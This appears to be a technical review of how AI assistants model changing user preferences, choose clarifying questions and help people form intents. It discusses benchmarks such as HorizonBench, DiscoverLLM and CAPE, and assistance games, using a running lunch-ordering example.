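
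All of these changes were simulated. In one set of tests, the researchers also used the date of the change to choose $\gamma$, and a designer wouldn't normally know that date.

Discounting is closely related to the switching model. Glaze and colleagues show that when the assistant is unsure, their rule works like multiplying the old log odds by $1-2H$, which is 0.8 for a 10% chance of change. The two methods differ when the assistant is confident, because plain discounting lacks the switching model's 90% cap on predictions. In the lunch example, with a discount of 0.8 per meal, it takes three pizzas rather than two for the assistant to favour "quick". Son and colleagues' method also doesn't account for time that passes without feedback. If no new labels arrive, the weights on the old ones all shrink by the same factor, so the best-fitting reward function stays the same.

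Evidence from real people is less favourable to discounting. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million film ratings that Netflix customers gave between 1999 and 2005. Koren tried many discount rates and got the best predictions with no discounting, even though people's tastes did change. People still liked much of what they used to like, and old ratings also showed which films appeal to the same people.

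These results are compatible. In Son and colleagues' hardest tests, nearly every old label was wrong and the old labels far outnumbered the new ones, so a method that weighted them equally learned the old preferences. Each Netflix customer gave few ratings, and most of the old ratings were still informative. Discounting makes sense when most of the old feedback is out of date, but a designer with little data about each person should be reluctant to discount old feedback if much of it still holds.

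### Moods, contexts and lasting changes

Instead of discounting old ratings, Koren tried to explain them. His model splits how generously a customer $u$ rates films on day $t$ into three parts:

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

The first part is the customer's usual level, the second is a slow drift away from it, and the third is specific to that day. The one-day part could reflect a mood, or someone else in the household using the account. Including the drift reduced the typical prediction error by 0.004 stars, and adding the one-day part reduced it by a further 0.013, so the one-day part mattered more. A model without it would partly treat an unusual day as a change in the customer.

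The way people give feedback can change while their preferences stay the same. Koren points out that a customer who once gave three stars to films they felt neutral about may start giving three stars to films they dislike. A designer should therefore consider letting both the preference and the feedback model change over time.

A temporary change in context can similarly look like a permanent change in preferences. Suppose a healthy type orders pizza twice in a week with a big deadline. If they choose like a quick type whenever they are busy, the two orders are exactly as probable as they would be after a permanent change, so the orders alone can't distinguish the two explanations. The next lunch after the deadline can help distinguish them. A salad would favour the temporary explanation by 3.3 to 1, and a pizza would favour the permanent one by 6.1 to 1. An assistant that can see the deadline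 in the person's calendar should wait for that lunch before revising its belief about the person's long-term preferences.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes behaviour as a product of stable traits, the situation, and the identity that the situation brings out, such as parent or employee. This suggests checking whether the old behaviour comes back whenever the old situation does. If so, the person probably hasn't changed.

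It isn't clear how much of people's behaviour depends on context in this way. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and scored them on 26 traits, values and attitudes. About 73% of the variation was between posts by the same person, and 27% was between people. But the 73% includes measurement error, which could be large. The researchers scored every post with two methods, and the two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of just 0.06. They attribute this to differences in calibration, but shifting or stretching a scale doesn't lower a correlation.

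An assistant can separate long-term from short-term preferences by keeping an estimate of each. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores both estimates for each user as lists of numbers and updates them from weak signals. The system counts an answer as a small success if the user carries on without correcting the assistant, and as a failure if they complain or repeat a preference. It also has to filter which signals lead to an update, because without the filter the stored numbers grew out of control and drifted in one direction.

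### How often life events change preferences

Using a switching model requires an estimate of how often people change, and there is little data on this for everyday preferences. To collect some, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 preferences on a seven-point scale, on topics such as food, daily routines, risk and planning. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they said whether it had happened and rated the six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

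Li and colleagues count an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that took place or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.6 points on average.

The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Minimum movement | Events that count as changing preferences |
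|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The criterion also counts movement that would have happened without the event. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people give inconsistent answers even over a few days. If each rating had an independent 13% chance of moving three points through noise alone, about 18% of events would meet the criterion without changing anyone's preferences. Real noise may well be lower, but the 17.5% can't be read as the share of events that cause a change. The participants were also unusual, since nearly all were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

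Still, a rough estimate of how often life events change preferences is useful, because it lets the assistant vary the chance of change. Suppose the assistant normally assumes a 1% chance of change between meals, but raises it to 17.5% when the person mentions a life event. After ten salads, one pizza raises the belief in "quick" to 8% on an ordinary day and to 57% after a new job or a move. The assistant can therefore ignore most whims and still react quickly when a change is more likely.

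### A benchmark with outdated answers

Li and colleagues used the survey to build HorizonBench, which tests whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. Real conversations are unsuitable for this because nobody knows for certain what the user preferred at each moment, so the researchers chose the preferences first and generated the conversations from them.

Language models generate roughly six months of conversations for each simulated user, averaging about 4,300 turns. Each user has a set of linked preferences, so a change in diet, for example, can affect which restaurants they like. A life event changes two to five of these preferences with a probability of 15%, and a short conversation then mentions the event without stating the new preferences. Later conversations sometimes express them.

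At the end, the tested model receives a message from the user and picks the best of five replies. Each reply suits a different preference, and if the user's preference has changed, one reply usually suits the old preference. In the published example, the user is a restaurant owner who at first likes stories and imagery when they need emotional support. After several upheavals, including a fire at the restaurant, they prefer step-by-step plans. When they ask for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the outdated reply tells an inspiring story and the correct reply gives three steps.

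The final test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Li and colleagues ran 25 models on it, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. The models averaged 26.3%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

These scores look worse than they are because of how the researchers chose the questions. They tested 45,006 candidate questions on five language models without the conversation history, and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer from common sense, but it also selects questions whose right answer looks unlikely to a language model. A model that learns nothing from the history can therefore easily score below 20%. When the researchers required only three of the five models to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points.

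Comparisons within the test are more informative. Every model did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1% versus 27.9% correct), so most of the difficulty doesn't come from change. The gap widened to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where users had expressed the preference within two weeks of the question. This suggests the problem isn't just that models lose track of distant information.

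Li and colleagues also looked at which wrong answers the models chose. The outdated reply accounted for 29.2% of errors, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Almost all of this excess came from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% in histories written by the other two models. The lower accuracy on changed preferences appeared in histories written by all three, so it is the stronger evidence that models fail to update.

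### Why better memory didn't help

On HorizonBench, searching old conversations for relevant passages gave worse results than supplying the full history. Developers often treat personalisation as a memory problem and give the model such a search tool. For questions about changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% with the ten turns that best matched the question's keywords. Searching by meaning gave 40% to 41%, and using the ten latest turns gave 43%. Mem0, a tool that writes down memories as conversations arrive, did about as well as the full history (19.9% against 19.3% for GPT-4.1).

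Search fails here because a conversation about a new job or a diagnosis may not mention the preference it changes. The keyword search found the crucial conversation for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could understand the evidence when they didn't have to find it. For 200 questions, they kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any that expressed the new preference. They ran this test on GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which are newer than any of the 25 models in the main results. In one version, they added a sentence in which the user explicitly states their new preference.

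| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, but adding the extra sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for one and 11 for the other. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. Both did worse when they had to answer from their own notes, even though they were instructed to record any preferences that had changed.

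This is good evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that remembering what someone said is a different ability from knowing what they want now. That difference doesn't explain all the errors, though, since GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the answer. Some replies may not express the intended preference clearly enough. When the two models read single replies and named the preference behind each, they matched the researchers' records about 82% of the time.

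### One designated new preference

The test also allows only one right answer for each change. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. That is plausible, but a new chief executive might equally want more time to think things through. A careful assistant would keep both possibilities open, but the benchmark gives no credit for this.

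Li and colleagues checked this with 60 questions. They showed three people the old preference and the user's messages about the life event, and asked which of the five preferences the user had now. A majority chose the designated answer on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%. The changes are therefore far from arbitrary, although these people had an easier task than the models because they knew which preference to think about. On the 42 questions where all three chose the designated answer, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra only 33.3%.

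But the check shows only that people find the same changes plausible. The survey data determined how often simulated preferences change and by how much, while a language model decided which new preference follows from which event. Real people might react quite differently to a fire or a promotion. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that simulated users become less realistic over long periods and can behave stereotypically. They call for data that tracks real people's preferences for longer.

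### Preferences that change more than once

HorizonBench tests a preference's current value, while PersonaMem-Evo, part of *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), follows preferences through several stages. For example, one simulated user likes intense hikes, avoids hiking after an injury, and then takes up gentle trail walks. The test has 505 four-option questions about ten simulated users, with conversation histories of about 175,000 tokens. Some questions are about which way a preference is changing, and these require six pieces of evidence on average.

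Xu and colleagues think memory tools make such questions harder by overwriting old information. If an assistant replaces "likes intense hikes" with "avoids hiking", it no longer has a record of what the person might return to once they recover. Their tool, EvoMem, adds a permanent log to an existing memory system. Each entry records what the memory contained before and after a change, the reason for the change, and the messages that prompted it.

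Across eight language models, the log raised average accuracy from 47.3% to 49.0%, a difference of eight or nine questions out of 505. One of the models got worse. Xu and colleagues also report that the share of preferences for which a model answered every question correctly rose from 40.0% to 43.2%. This measure is less demanding than it sounds, since the 505 questions cover 313 preferences, an average of fewer than two questions each.

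In a more detailed analysis of one set of results, the log helped most with questions about how a preference develops, raising accuracy from 46.6% to 51.7%. But the memory contained all the evidence needed for 92.2% of these questions even without the log, and for 96.6% with it. As in HorizonBench, the models usually had the information but failed to infer the person's present preferences from it.

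## Asking questions and helping people form intentions

When past feedback doesn't make clear what someone wants now, an assistant can ask them. This works well if they already know. But someone who hasn't thought about lunch may not have a preference yet, and the assistant may first have to help them form one, for example by showing them a menu.

### Measuring what a question reveals

If the person knows what they want, the assistant can pick the question that should reduce its uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

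$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

Its unit is the bit. Even odds between two types have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero.

Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% belief in "healthy", which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and asks "Salad or pizza?" The person says salad 57% of the time, which raises the belief to 77% and leaves 0.78 bits. Otherwise they say pizza, which lowers it to 14% and leaves 0.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.70 bits, so the question's *expected information gain* is 0.30 bits.

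There is another way to get this number. Let $q$ be the answer. The uncertainty about the type and the answer together is the same whichever one the assistant learns first, so $H(\theta) + H(q \mid \theta) = H(q) + H(\theta \mid q)$. Rearranging gives

$$I(\theta; q) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid q) = H(q) - H(q \mid \theta)$$

Here $H(\theta \mid q)$ is the average uncertainty about the type after the answer, and $H(q \mid \theta)$ is how unpredictable the answer would be, on average, if the assistant already knew the type. In the example, the last expression is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30, as before.

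The last expression is large when the assistant can't predict the answer but the person can answer easily, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) used this measure to choose comparisons for teaching robots, partly because hard questions produce bad feedback. "Do you want lunch?" has no information gain if both types always say yes. A choice between two identical salads also has none, because the answer doesn't depend on the person's type, even though the assistant can't predict it.

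### Informative questions that don't help

A question can reveal a lot about someone without leading to a better choice of lunch for them. Suppose half of healthy types belong to a gym and no quick types do. Asking about gym membership then has slightly higher information gain than asking "Salad or pizza?"

| Question | Information gain | Average value of the lunch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 1.00 |
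| "Do you want lunch?" | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Do you belong to a gym?" | 0.31 bits | 1.00 |
| "Salad or pizza?" | 0.30 bits | 1.25 |

Without asking a question, the assistant would order salad. If the person says they belong to a gym, they must be a healthy type, so salad is still the best order. If they say they don't, the assistant's probability that they are a healthy type falls to one third, and salad and pizza have the same expected value, 0.67. The assistant can order salad after either answer, so it gains nothing by asking about the gym. Asking "Salad or pizza?" is more useful, despite its lower information gain, because the answer can change the order.

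*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) similarly argues that, for robots, reducing uncertainty about the reward function may be the wrong objective if the designer cares about something else. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested this idea with ambiguous questions and simulated users. Their system estimates how much each answer would improve the final result, and weighs the burden of asking against acting now. With GPT-5.4-mini, its answers were similar in quality to those of two other versions, one that maximised information gain and one that kept asking until its uncertainty was low enough, but those versions asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

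Information gain is still a sensible measure when the assistant doesn't know which decisions it will face, such as when it is getting to know a new user.

### Learning which preferences go together

A new user could have dozens of relevant preferences, but few people will answer a question about each. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, a system that needs fewer questions because it first learns, from the complete preference profiles of many users, which preferences tend to go together. If people who want detailed explanations usually also want worked examples, CAPE can use one answer about detail to infer something about both.

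CAPE represents a new user with a latent variable $z$, like the person's type in the lunch example, and updates a probability distribution over $z$ by Bayes' rule after each answer. It then selects the question with the highest expected information gain about $z$ or, in some domains, the question whose answer it predicts with the least certainty. After five questions, it predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences the questions didn't cover, and a language model writes a reply to suit that profile.

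Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions, with simulated users who each cared about two to four preferences on average. A reply written without any information about the user scores 0%, and one written from the user's true profile scores 100%. These are averages over the four domains:

| Method | Questions asked | Alignment with the user's preferences |
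|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to ask informative questions | 5 | 25.3% |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5% |
| Assuming that everyone has average preferences | 0 | 75.5% |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8% |

To match CAPE, the reinforcement learning system needed at least 2.5 times as many questions in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two domains, it still did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

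Reinforcement learning struggled because it gave the model a single reward at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had helped. The model ended up asking everyone nearly the same questions. In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work, and one of them strongly dislikes a conversational tone. CAPE next asks that user about formal definitions and the other about humour. The reinforcement learning system asks both about academic citations, which neither cares about.

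Assuming that users have average preferences (the third row of the table) required no questions and still beat reinforcement learning. CAPE's five questions added only 5.3 percentage points to that. The choice of questions mattered less than the model of how preferences go together. Five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones, but without that model, even many questions barely improved on assuming average preferences. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that CAPE doesn't help users form preferences they haven't considered.

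### When the model of people is wrong

CAPE needs complete profiles from many people, which a designer may not have. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses a language model to fill this gap. It starts with 2,058 personas, each based on a real American who had answered more than 500 survey questions. For each persona, the language model estimates the probability of every possible answer to a question, so a designer can add questions that nobody has answered before. The system then treats a new user as one of these personas and applies Bayes' rule exactly, as in the lunch example but with 2,058 types instead of two.

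The test used data from 17,692 respondents to an international survey of values. The system could ask each person up to 86 questions and had to predict their answers to five others. One version chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, and another used the same list for everyone. The table shows the average prediction loss, where lower is better and guessing would score 1.386.

| Questions asked | Chosen for each person | Same list for everyone |
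|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Adapting the questions helped at first, but a fixed list of 20 questions did better than either 20 adaptive ones or all 86. The differences are small, since a loss of 1.039 corresponds to a typical probability of 35% for the answer people actually gave, and 0.977 to 38%. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that because real people don't exactly match any persona, early answers can lead the system to the wrong one, and it then chooses questions based on that mistake. Similarly, an assistant that models people only as wanting healthy or quick meals will assign one of those types to someone who just wants the cheapest lunch, and may become more confident with every order.

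The starting belief can also be wrong because of how someone taught the system. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot may wrongly conclude that distance from people doesn't matter. If it is confident in this conclusion and chooses questions by information gain, it has little reason to ask about distance, and it wastes early questions before finding the error.

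Their method sorts a task's features into three groups. It keeps what the robot learned about features the person taught well, discards what the robot learned about features the person neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so the ordinary information gain formula selects questions about them. The robot also tells the person which feature to focus on when they answer.

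In simulations, correcting the starting belief improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, the corrected belief and the instruction to focus each improved the result, and combining them improved it further. However, the researchers told the system which features were neglected, whereas a deployed robot would have to detect them itself.

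Telling people what to focus on has a drawback, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others. For example, asking someone to judge lunches only by speed can't reveal how much health they would give up for a faster one. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit therefore peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature.

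### Questions people can't answer yet

All of these methods assume that the person has an answer. If there is an even chance that someone hasn't decided between salad and pizza and will answer at random, the expected information gain from asking them falls from 0.30 bits to 0.07.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that what helps an undecided person depends on the product feature. Most shoppers can say how much they want to spend, but they may need to see several necklines before they know which they like, and few could choose between viscose and lyocell fabric without an explanation. Economists call these search, experience and credence features, respectively.

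To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and asked each about ten features. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and everyone asked for help at least once. They then stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. These figures probably overstate how often the help produced a real preference, because any written preference counted and people sometimes answer questions on which they have no view.

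Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers, in which an assistant has five turns to find out what the shopper wants before recommending items. When shoppers could answer every question, GPT-5.2 led them to the right item 57.0% of the time. When shoppers needed examples or explanations before they could answer some questions, this fell to 27.7%. The five models tested asked a median of between 6.5 and 9.5 questions per conversation, but the median number of explanations was zero. The models did show examples, but often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these descriptions with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Stronger models have since appeared and may do better.

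### How DiscoverLLM works

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help people who have only a vague idea of what they want. The training uses simulated users because in real conversations nobody can observe how far someone's intent has developed.

Each simulated user is built from a finished piece of work, such as a story. A language model lists its specific requirements, makes them more general in several steps, and arranges the results in trees. In a tree about the subject of a poem, "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". A typical user has about 27 intents spread over five or six trees.

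At the start of the conversation, the user has discovered only a few broad intents. They can express only what they have discovered, so a user who has discovered only the intent "pet" can't ask for a cat. If an intent is just emerging, they can hint at it, for example by asking for a smaller animal.

The assistant's reply determines what the user discovers next. If $I_t$ is the set of discovered intents and $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ contains the undiscovered intents one step below them, then

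$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{v \in \mathcal{R}(I_t) : \phi(r_t, v) = 1\}$$

Here $\phi(r_t, v)$ is 1 if the reply $r_t$ asks specifically about intent $v$ or includes a draft that satisfies it. A poem about a cat would therefore lead the user to discover that they want a cat. They can then discover more specific intents, such as wanting a tabby cat.

The simulator also counts near misses, to imitate how people work out what they want by seeing what they don't want. If the hidden intent is a cat, a poem about a dog adds 0.25 to a running total. The simulator draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each intent, and once the total passes it, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, or from emerging to discovered.

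The reward for each reply is the number of newly discovered intents, minus a penalty for length:

$$R(r_t) = |I_{t+1}| - |I_t| - \min\big(\lambda \max(0,\, \text{tokens}(r_t) - \tau),\, 1\big)$$

Most of the training uses $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\tau = 250$ tokens (word fragments). A 750-token reply that uncovers two intents scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Kim and colleagues create training data by having two language models each write a reply at every turn, then continuing the conversation from the reply with the higher reward. They train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on this data to imitate the better replies, to prefer them to the worse ones, or both. They also train one version of Qwen directly on the reward.

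### Results in three domains

The tests covered creative writing, technical writing and drawings made with code. Each domain had 100 simulated users, and each conversation had five turns. The discovery score is the share of intents the user discovered, excluding those that all the models or none of them uncovered.

| | Best alternative | Best version of DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 |
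| Llama, technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | 48.9 |

DiscoverLLM did better in five of the six cases. The table slightly overstates its advantage, because the best version differed between cases and a designer would have to pick one in advance. Kim and colleagues think it didn't help Llama with technical writing because news articles share conventions that have to be in place first, and the model kept varying them. They also changed the simulator in four ways, including replacing the language model behind it, and DiscoverLLM kept a lead of about 3 to 4 points after each change.

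The best versions of the model alternated between offering several options and developing one of them. The original Qwen almost always revised a single draft, even when the user's feedback was vague. Training by imitation alone made the model keep offering options without settling on one.

### Why showing options beat open questions

Before training either model, the researchers instructed both to help users discover their intents. Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score fell in all three domains, including from 45.6 to 40.0 in drawing. Qwen offered concrete options instead, and its score rose from 35.2 to 39.0 in creative writing and held steady or rose slightly in the other two domains. CollabLLM, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained mostly to ask clarifying questions, also scored lower than the original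 Llama.

The simulator's rules make this result almost inevitable. Open questions fail because a user who hasn't discovered "cat" can't answer "What kind of pet?", whereas "Would you like a cat?" works because it names a specific possibility. The comparison is therefore mainly between open and specific replies, and a specific question can work as well as a draft. *AcCoRD* (2026) uses a similar rule for simulated shoppers, who don't reveal some preferences until the assistant mentions the particular value, not just the general category.

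Evidence from real people is more useful here. The sweater shoppers often chose to see examples before answering, which suggests that the rule reflects how people actually behave. But they also answered many questions directly, so this doesn't show that questions are generally worse than options.

Kim and colleagues also ran a study in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three assistants. Of the people using DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original Qwen and 72% for the instructed Qwen. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people, so DiscoverLLM led the original model by one person, though it reached high ratings earlier in the conversation. Some participants felt that DiscoverLLM "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming. People using the instructed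 Qwen complained that it wasted time before starting the task.

### Do the intents exist beforehand?

DiscoverLLM's simulated users have intents before the conversation starts, never abandon them, and never adopt one just because the assistant suggested it. Each assumption makes the reward easier to compute, but some are more realistic than others.

Each simulated user is built from a finished work, so its intents, down to the most specific, exist before the conversation starts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may start with no direction at all and form their intent entirely during the conversation. The assistant then has no single right option to find, because several different poems might have satisfied the person equally well.

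In a check of the study's 75 conversations for abandoned intents, only four contained a real reversal, such as a request for free verse followed by a request to make it rhyme. This is reassuring for short writing tasks, which took participants about 15 minutes on average, but people probably change their minds more often over a month of planning a wedding. A language model also selected which conversations to check manually, so the count excludes any reversals it missed.

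The assumption that the assistant doesn't create intents is the hardest to defend. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that people designing their own feeds often adopted, edited or reacted against the system's suggestions, and concluded that suggestions shape preferences. In DiscoverLLM's simulator, a poem about a dog can only bring the user closer to wanting a cat, whereas a real person might decide they want a dog.

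Suppose an assistant shows someone a curry and they say "Yes, that's what I want!" They may have recognised a wish they already had or formed it on the spot, and the conversation could look the same either way. A designer could investigate by randomly showing different options to similar people. If those who see curry usually end up wanting curry and those who see soup usually end up wanting soup, the options are at least partly creating the preferences. That isn't always bad, since people often want help making up their minds, but it makes their later choices weaker evidence of what they wanted beforehand. It also gives the assistant some power to steer what people come to want.

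### When to ask, show options or proceed

The right approach depends on why the request is incomplete. In Ram and colleagues' terms, the assistant should ask if the intent is underexpressed, show a few meaningfully different options if it is indeterminate, and proceed if it is underconstrained and any reasonable result would do.

The assistant often can't tell from the request alone which of these cases applies, so it can combine a question with options, such as "Do you have something in mind, or would you like to see a few lunches?" *Social Media Feed Elicitation* also recommends letting people mark an answer as tentative or "not sure".

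The person's reactions can show that the assistant has chosen the wrong approach:

| Approach | When it fits | Signs that it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The person probably knows the answer, and it could change what the assistant does | They say "not sure" or "something different", or the question repeats what they have already said |
| Show options | They can't describe what they want but would recognise it | They state a firm requirement that rules out every option, or find the choice overwhelming |
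| Explain | They lack the knowledge to form a preference | They already know the subject, or the explanation doesn't affect their choice |
| Proceed | Any reasonable result would do, or the assistant already knows enough | They reject the result for a reason that one question would have revealed, or several revisions bring vague complaints |

GPT-5.2 made two of these mistakes in the shopping benchmark. About 20% of its questions asked shoppers to confirm preferences they had already stated clearly. For example, it asked whether a "strong adult female lead" was a strict requirement for a film. In 37% of conversations, it also stopped talking to the shopper after two turns and started its search, although it could have used three more turns to help them work out what they wanted.

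## Acting while the goal is uncertain

GPT-5.2 stopped asking questions too early in the shopping benchmark, but an assistant can also ask too many, since each one takes up the person's time. The assistant has to weigh that time against how much the answer would improve what it does next.

### Learning first, or learning while acting

Standard RLHF trains a reward model first, then keeps it fixed while training the policy. A system that will receive no more feedback can only average over its uncertainty about the reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) shows that the best policy in this case maximises the mean of the possible reward functions.

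A system that can keep learning should sometimes act differently from one that can't. Suppose the assistant has to pick a restaurant at eleven, and the person will say what they want at noon. A salad bar sells only salad, while a café sells both lunches, each worth 10% less than usual. If the person is equally likely to be either type, the salad bar is worth 1.0. If the assistant ignores what it will hear at noon, it values the café at only 0.9, the average value of the café's salad. If it takes the noon message into account, the café is worth 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, which makes it the better choice. The essay *a sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals* describes the general pattern, in which a system that expects to keep learning has a reason to preserve options and to leave each question until the answer becomes relevant.

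### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a model in which a person and a system act in the same environment and share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game consists of:

- a set of states $S$, such as what is in the basket and what time it is
- a set of actions for the person, $A^H$, and another for the system, $A^R$
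- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, which gives the probability of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, such as the person's type, and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ over the starting state and the parameters
- a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards

Both players try to maximise the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

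The system's objective is always to get reward for the person, and learning about $\theta$ only makes it better at this. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could go wrong. If a robot watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts their reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. The system's objective also doesn't include approval, so the system gains nothing extra when the person rates a lunch highly by mistake.

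Finding the best strategies for two players at once is hard. It becomes easier if the designer fixes a model of how the person acts, $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. The person is then part of the environment, with one hidden property, $\theta$, and the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem in which a single decision maker can't see the whole state. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit this result to Shah and others (2020). The system also uses the model of the person as its feedback model when it updates its belief about $\theta$, so any mistake in the model about the person's options, errors or beliefs leads to mistakes in what the system does.

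Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that, when the person's strategy isn't fixed, finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to solving a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of $\theta$. The best strategies depend only on the current state and the system's belief. However, this result assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies before the game starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible in reality. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues instead give efficient learning algorithms for players who interact repeatedly. They measure success by how far the total reward falls short of what the best pair of strategies in hindsight would have earned.

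The original definition also assumes that the person knows $\theta$ and that $\theta$ doesn't change. Someone who hasn't decided what they want for lunch doesn't fit this model.

### Ask or order?

In the lunch example, the hidden state is the person's type, and the assistant can order salad, order pizza or ask. Let $p$ be its belief in "healthy" and $c$ the cost of a question. The value of the situation is then

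$$V(p) = \max\big\{\,2p,\;\; 1-p,\;\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V(p')]\,\big\}$$

where $p'$ is the belief after the answer. The three terms are the values of salad, pizza and asking.

Suppose the answer always reveals the person's type. The assistant would then order salad for a healthy type, worth 2, and pizza for a quick type, worth 1, so the average value is $2p + (1-p) = 1 + p$. Asking pays if it costs less than the difference between this and the best order without asking:

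| Belief in "healthy" | Best order without asking | Value after a perfect answer | Most that a question can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pizza, 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 33% | Either, 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | Salad, 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 77% | Salad, 1.54 | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| 99% | Salad, 1.98 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

At even odds, a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 0.5. After the person picks salad once, the belief rises to 77%, and a question is worth asking only if the penalty is less than about 0.23. A question is most valuable when the belief is one third, where the two lunches are equally good, although the information gain from a perfect answer is highest at even odds.

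These figures are for one lunch. If the assistant will order 20 lunches for the same person and gets no other feedback, a perfect answer is worth up to 10 when the odds are even, so the assistant should be willing to ask a much more annoying question.

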